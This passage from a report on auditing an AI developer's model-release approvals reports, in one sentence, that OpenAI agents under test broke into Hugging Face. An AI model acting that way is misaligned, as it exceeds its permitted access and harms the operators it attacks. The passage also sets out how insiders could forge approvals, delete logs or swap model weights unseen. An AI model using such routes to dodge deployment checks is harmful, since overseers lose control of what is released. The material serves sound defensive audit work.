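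Seven of the engineer's former colleagues have the same right and need it for their work, so removing her access would reduce the risk of a swapped file only slightly. Ostrey can accept that risk for the seven if someone promptly examines any write to an approved version's files. If nobody does, that is a more serious finding than her leftover access, because any of the seven could replace an approved model without being challenged.

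Any of the 40 engineers could have used the pipeline's key to bypass the approval rule, and the logs would show only the pipeline's name. An extra delivery at an odd hour might attract attention, but one made a few minutes after a genuine release could pass for a retry.

The number of people matters here as well as the right. If each engineer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing the key or letting someone steal it during the seven months, the chance of at least one such event would be about 4%:

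1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.039

The individual figure is invented, and no auditing standard gives a percentage at which a risk stops being remote. But it would be hard to convince a prudent official that the risk was negligible when no other control would have stopped someone with the key from changing what Ostrey's users received. The auditor can't rely on the approval rule for these 14 releases because, even if the rule worked every time the pipeline ran, the auditor doesn't know that users got only what the pipeline released.

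Staff signed in to the break-glass accounts 11 times during the year, mostly for drills. They made changes in four of those sessions, one of which was not reviewed. The missing review might have been a slip. For a frequent control, the Institute of Internal Auditors lets a tester examine more cases and, if they are all clean, presume that an exception was isolated. The auditor can't do that here because only four sessions at Ostrey involved changes, and the auditor has already examined them all.

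The session lasted only 35 minutes, but the engineer might have added an approver or switched off a check and left the change in place. The auditor can't rely on later approvals until someone has reviewed the session's log and confirmed what the engineer changed. Approvals from before the session are unaffected. If the log is intact and shows that the engineer only restored an approved version, the missing review is a minor deficiency.

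Leaving the five service accounts out of the access reviews is a different sort of failure, because it doesn't mean that any of them had too much access. The auditor can examine them directly in a day or two. The omission needn't prevent reliance if their rights were appropriate all year and only suitable people could obtain their credentials, but at Ostrey 40 engineers could read one of those credentials.

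The administrator's access undermines reliance on the approvals the most, because this person could add accounts, use them to supply both signatures, and then delete the log entries. Other staff might notice the new model, but the registry would show two signatures. The power to change the list of approvers would not by itself rule out relying on the approvals, because Ostrey could have someone else review a log of every change to the list.

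The Institute of Internal Auditors uses a similar example, in which a company fails to limit database administrators' access but monitors what they do to its accounts. The monitoring can make up for the failure, but only for the records it covers. At Ostrey the monitoring isn't reliable for any records, because the administrator can delete the evidence and no other copy exists. The log would look clean whether the administrator had behaved perfectly or had committed a careful fraud. Without other evidence, the auditor can't rely on any of the year's 24 approvals, even though there is no sign that the administrator did anything wrong.

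### Judging the findings together

The Institute of Internal Auditors groups failures first by the objective they affect and then by the automated control that depends on those objectives. All six of Ostrey's findings fall into one group because they all affect the two-signature rule, and together they affect all four assumptions behind it. The administrator could create false approvals, the engineer could replace files, someone in the unreviewed session could have altered the rule, and the exposed key opened another route to users.

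Some findings also weaken the evidence that made other findings look harmless. The auditor cleared the departed approver partly because the registry showed no signatures after the departure date. The administrator can delete the registry's logs and may be able to alter its records, so the auditor can no longer rely on that evidence. The record of the emergency session has the same problem if the engineer worked in the registry. The evidence about the engineer who changed teams is more reliable because it comes from the weight store, which keeps separate logs.

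A dishonest administrator with access to the registry's database could exploit the leftover name. Adding a new approver might attract attention, but forging a signature under the departed approver's name wouldn't change the list of approvers, and the person best placed to object no longer works there.

The exposed key also makes the incomplete reviews more serious. KPMG notes that a periodic review can serve as a compensating control when a company fails to prevent unsuitable access. Ostrey can't rely on its reviews for this because its reviewers never saw the pipeline's account, so they had no occasion to ask who could read its key.

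These two findings may both have arisen because nobody at Ostrey is responsible for service accounts. The findings about the departed approver and the engineer who changed teams may both have arisen because the company updates its central directory when people leave or move, but not the separate lists in the registry and the weight store. According to the Institute of Internal Auditors, a company can fix such weaknesses effectively only by dealing with the cause. The auditor should also look for further examples, starting with the keys of the other four service accounts.

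If Ostrey had neither the exposed key nor the administrator with excessive privileges, relying on the year's approvals would probably be reasonable, provided the remaining checks found no problems. The auditor would need to confirm that the departed approver's login no longer worked, check the engineer's writes, examine the emergency session and inspect the five service accounts. Some auditors might still refuse, because the guide's last step allows for a company with so many deficiencies that a reasonable person would doubt its managers were paying enough attention. It is not clear that four findings among 31 identities are enough to raise that doubt.

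Given all six findings, the auditor can't rely on the registry's approvals for any part of the year. In an afternoon, Ostrey could replace the key and remove the administrator's right to delete logs. This would make the next release safer, but it wouldn't show whether users got the right model in the previous 24 releases.

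## What evidence can restore reliance after an access finding?

To find out what users received from Ostrey's past releases, the auditor can trace every use of the pipeline's exposed key, compare the files users received with the files the approvers tested, or look for another control that was working at the time. If none of that is enough, the auditor can check every release directly, without relying on the approval rule.

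The key is a hard case because 40 engineers could read it and the logs record every use under the pipeline's name. Suppose an engineer pasted the key into a shared project's settings on 1 June and Ostrey cancelled it on 31 December. Ten of the year's 24 releases came before 1 June, and the other 14 came while the key was exposed.

### Tracing every use of the key

A look-back is an examination of records to learn whether anyone used improper access while they had it. The auditor first sets the period to examine, which runs from when the wrong people could first read the key until the key stops working. Deleting the key from the settings page doesn't end that period, since anyone who read it could have kept a copy. If the history of the settings is missing, the auditor should start from the last date Ostrey can show the key was private.

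The auditor then lists everything the pipeline's account did in that period, using the logs of each system that accepts the key. The list includes deliveries to the serving system, file accesses in the weight store, and any new credentials or permissions on the cloud platform. New credentials matter because someone who used the key once to create another credential would no longer need the key.

Finally, the auditor matches each action to an approved release. Suppose the serving system logged 17 deliveries. Fourteen belong to pipeline runs that found two signatures, and two are retries with their own run numbers. The remaining delivery came from a laptop six minutes after a genuine release and has no run number, so the auditor must treat it as a possible misuse of the key.

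If the log is complete and every delivery has a matching run, the auditor can conclude that nobody used the key to make an extra delivery. The auditor still doesn't know whether each delivery contained the right file, because a log entry that reads "version 19" may record only the label the sender supplied.

### When a look-back fails

A clean look-back is worth little if the logs would have looked the same after a misuse.

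The most obvious problem is a log that the wrong person can edit. At Ostrey, the auditor can't safely match deliveries against approvals that the registry administrator may have altered. *AS 2301*, the PCAOB's standard on responding to audit risks, states that the value of evidence that exists only electronically usually depends on the controls over its accuracy and completeness. The auditor therefore has to test who can change a log before relying on it.

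Logs can also be incomplete. A storage service may record changes to its settings but not the writing of individual files. The auditor can test for gaps by looking for events that certainly happened, such as the 14 genuine deliveries. If any are missing, the auditor can't treat the absence of a bad delivery from the log as evidence that none occurred. Finding all 14 is encouraging, but a delivery that reached the serving machines by an unusual route might still go unlogged.

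Many companies delete logs after a fixed time. If Ostrey keeps its logs for 90 days, on 31 December they reach back only to early October and cover six of the 14 releases, leaving no logs for the other eight. Ostrey should suspend the deletion as soon as it learns of the exposure, because it could lose the evidence for another release with each fortnight of delay.

The pipeline does the same few things at every release, so the auditor can match all of its shared account's activity to releases without knowing which engineer was responsible. The engineer's name matters only if something doesn't match. Sharing is a bigger problem when administrators use the account for varied repairs, because misuse may look just like ordinary work. If two approvers share an account, the auditor can't tell from the log whether two people signed.

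Forged credentials are worse because someone who holds the key that signs Ostrey's access tokens can make a valid token in anyone's name, including an approver's. A look-back at the pipeline's account alone would miss this misuse, so the auditor would have to examine every identity for which that person could have made a token. If the system that issues tokens keeps a protected record of each one, the auditor can search for used tokens that are missing from the record. Without such a record, the auditor may be unable to tell a forged token from a real one.

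### Comparing the files

After its 2026 incident, Hugging Face searched for unauthorised changes and also compared digests, and Ostrey could do the same. When approvers test a version, they record the digest of its files. Each serving machine computes the digest of the files it loads and logs the result. If the two values match, the machine loaded the files that the approvers tested, regardless of who had the key in the meantime.

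For the 14 releases, the auditor needs the approved digests from somewhere the registry administrator can't edit, such as test reports the approvers saved elsewhere. It also needs the digest for every load during the seven months, including restarts and newly added machines. If Ostrey starts logging digests only after it discovers the problem, it can check the model running that day but not the 13 earlier releases, unless it kept copies of the files it served.

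For this finding, a complete set of matches is better evidence than a clean look-back because it is about what users received. It doesn't show whether the approvals were genuine or whether anyone changed the safety filters around the model, and it can't reveal a load that the machine didn't log.

The comparison will fail even if nobody has tampered with the weights if Ostrey compresses its models after approval. Developers often store weights with fewer bits per number to make a model cheaper to run, and the compressed file has a different digest. In principle, the auditor could repeat the compression on the approved file and compare the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 popular repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face and found that none recorded all the conditions needed to do this reliably. They then tried to reproduce eight files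 from four of the repositories. Using only the information on each model's public page, they matched one file exactly. After adding a missing compiler setting and the compression format of each part of the model, they matched seven on one common type of processor.

A developer that compresses its own models can record these details, so it should do better than an outsider. It also needs to keep any calibration file that guided the compression. When Liu and Tsai recomputed such a file from the same text, 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights came out different.

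An auditor shouldn't accept a near match instead. In the same study, normal differences between computers could hide random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, and the statistical test did not detect a targeted edit at all. A simpler solution for Ostrey is to compress first and have the approvers test the compressed file, which is the one users will get.

### What a signature adds and what it doesn't prove

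An attacker who can edit the recorded digest can make a replaced file match. Model signing makes this harder. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The signer lists all of a model's files with their digests and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can later check the signature and the files. The list can include configuration files as well as weights.

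If each Ostrey approver signed such a list after testing, the registry administrator could no longer forge an approval by writing to the database, because doing so would require an approver's private key.

Somebody still has to check the signature, and OpenSSF recommends doing so each time a model is used, including when a team selects it for deployment. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), some producers, including NVIDIA, sign their models, but signature checks still have to be enforced manually when a serving system downloads the models. An auditor can check a signature months later if Ostrey kept it with the files, but by then users will already have been using the model.

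A bad model can also carry a valid signature. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), another industry group, describes an integrity claim as an identity's statement that a model has a particular digest. The statement could be false, or someone else could have made it in that identity's name. The method in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* uses a signature to link a model to the program that produced it. If Ostrey's pipeline signed models and the exposed key let people act as the pipeline, any of the 40 engineers could have signed a bad model, and the signature would pass every check.

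A public record of signatures would help to expose this. *model-signing 1.1.1*, which describes a tool for signing models, explains that signers can watch an append-only log for signatures they don't recognise. A company can also run a private log, but then it has to ask who administers it.

A signature also doesn't show how a file reached users. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that if two registries hold the same signed file, the signatures are identical.

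Finally, the check covers only the file. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current methods verify the model but not the libraries and drivers that run it. Sharif's draft specification for tracing AI models adds that signing stored files doesn't cover a model's outputs. An auditor who has verified the file on a serving machine still has to confirm that users' questions went to that machine.

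### Another control that was already working

The auditor may not need to reconstruct the seven months if a compensating control covered the same risk. In KPMG's example, a company fails to remove a former employee's access on time. The chief information officer notices this in a monthly review, and managers remove the access at once and establish that nobody used it. The review and the follow-up together compensate for the failed leaver process.

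The other control has to cover the whole period from the original control's failure until its repair. It also has to address the same risk, and some controls only appear to do so. In another of KPMG's examples, a company can't rely on its software to record sales correctly, so it relies instead on a check that the detailed sales records agree with the main ledger. That check provides no evidence that the sales were real. Ostrey would make the same mistake if it relied on a weekly comparison of the registry's releases with the pipeline's list of runs, because a file delivered with the stolen key would appear in neither.

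An hourly program that compared the digest on every serving machine with the approved digests would address the right risk, but Ostrey had no such program during the seven months. If it had, the auditor would put a harmless unapproved file on one machine to see whether the program raised an alert. The auditor would also check that the program ran throughout the period and covered every machine, find out who could edit the approved digests, and review past alerts and how staff responded to them.

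Even a program that passed these tests would miss some misuse. If someone served a bad model for 40 minutes, an hourly check would miss it about one time in three. Whether that is precise enough depends on how much harm the model could do in that time. KPMG adds that a compensating control may limit the severity of a failure but never removes the failure, and can't reduce its severity below the harm already known. An auditor who finds one bad release therefore can't treat it as a near miss, however good the monitoring is.

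### Checking every release directly

When the controls an auditor tested are ineffective, the PCAOB lets the auditor either test other controls over the same matter or reassess the risk and change the direct checks accordingly. At Ostrey, the second option would mean checking each release without relying on the registry's approvals.

The auditor starts with the serving machines' records of every file they loaded, not with the registry's list of releases. For each file, the auditor obtains the test results, compares the digests, and asks the two approvers to confirm from their own notes that they approved that version. Each of the nine approvers has about five of the 48 signatures to confirm. If an approver has no notes and only vaguely remembers a release in March, the auditor could repeat some of the tests on a saved copy of the file, though a carefully altered model might get the same scores.

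If everything agrees, the auditor has good evidence that the 24 releases were properly approved, despite the exposed key and the registry administrator's access. The auditor still needs some controls, because the checking depends on the serving machines' records. Direct checking also doesn't show that the approval rule would stop a bad release next month.

Some would argue that AI developers should do this for every release. At three hours each, Ostrey's 24 releases would take 72 hours, or about two working weeks for one person. That labor would cost very little compared with training a model, and it would avoid a long argument about which access findings matter.

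But public releases may be a small share of the models a developer uses. Staff may use new versions internally for months before customers see them, and engineers may update a model often. Each round of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) changes the weights and requires a new digest and signature. Public figures on internal deployments are scarce, so suppose Ostrey makes 30 a week. That is 1,560 a year, and checking them at the same rate would take 4,680 hours, more than two people's full-time work. If one deployment were bad, a random sample of 60 would have less than a 4% chance of including it.

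Internal deployments can also cause harm. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested and were not on sale. Direct checking therefore works well for an auditor of last year's public releases but poorly for a developer that wants to control everything it runs. For internal use, Ostrey would need an automated comparison on every machine, and the auditor would have to test who can change the comparison program and its list of approved digests.

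### Relying on part of the year

An auditor doesn't have to accept or reject the whole year, because the period of reliance can be shorter.

If the key were Ostrey's only problem, the auditor could rely on the rule for the ten releases from January to May and check the 14 from June to December directly. This split depends heavily on the 1 June date, because if the engineer had also sent the key to a colleague in April, the auditor would have to check the four releases from April and May too.

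An auditor needs to set the end of the window as carefully as the beginning. Reliance can't resume in January just because the old key no longer works. Someone with the key might have used it in August to create another credential or change a setting, and either could outlast the key.

With all six findings, Ostrey has no good months to set apart, so the auditor has to check all 24 releases directly.

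### What to fix and retest

The PCAOB lets an auditor giving an opinion on controls at year-end skip testing the old version of a control if the new one has run long enough to test. If the auditor also wants to rely on the old version for earlier months, its weaknesses still matter.

The PCAOB's *AS 6115*, a standard for confirming that a company has repaired a serious weakness, requires the company to identify every control needed to achieve the objective, including existing ones that it didn't change. The auditor then tests both their design and their operation. At Ostrey, the main repairs and tests might be these:

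| What Ostrey has to fix | How the auditor could retest it |
|---|---|
| The exposed key still works | Try it on every system that accepted it |
| Too many people can obtain the pipeline's credential | Request one from an ordinary engineer's account and from an unrelated job |
| Someone may have left other access behind | Compare accounts, keys and settings from before 1 June with today's, and trace each difference to an approval |
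| The serving system accepts files without checking them | Send an unapproved file in a test environment and confirm that the system refuses it |
| The registry administrator can delete logs | Delete a test entry and confirm that a protected copy survives |
| Reviews leave out service accounts | Repeat the next review and check who can read each credential |

How long the repaired controls have to run is a matter of judgement. According to the PCAOB, controls that operate daily or almost continuously can be tested as of almost any date, while broader ones take longer. The auditor could test in a day whether the serving system rejects unapproved files, but would have to wait up to three months for a quarterly access review.

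Three months would be a reasonable minimum for Ostrey, with the auditor checking each release directly in the meantime. That period covers only about six releases, too few to prove much by themselves. If one release in ten were still bypassing the rule, all six would comply about 53% of the time (0.9⁶), so most of the assurance has to come from the tests in the table.

The PCAOB also warns that a weakness may be too pervasive for this kind of targeted retest. If the company and its auditor have trouble identifying everything it affects, they should address it in the next full audit of controls. Ostrey's weakness is probably that pervasive, because its six findings affect all four assumptions behind the approval rule. Until an auditor has retested access across the registry, the weight store, the pipeline and the serving system, anyone who finds two signatures in the registry should also check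 the release directly.
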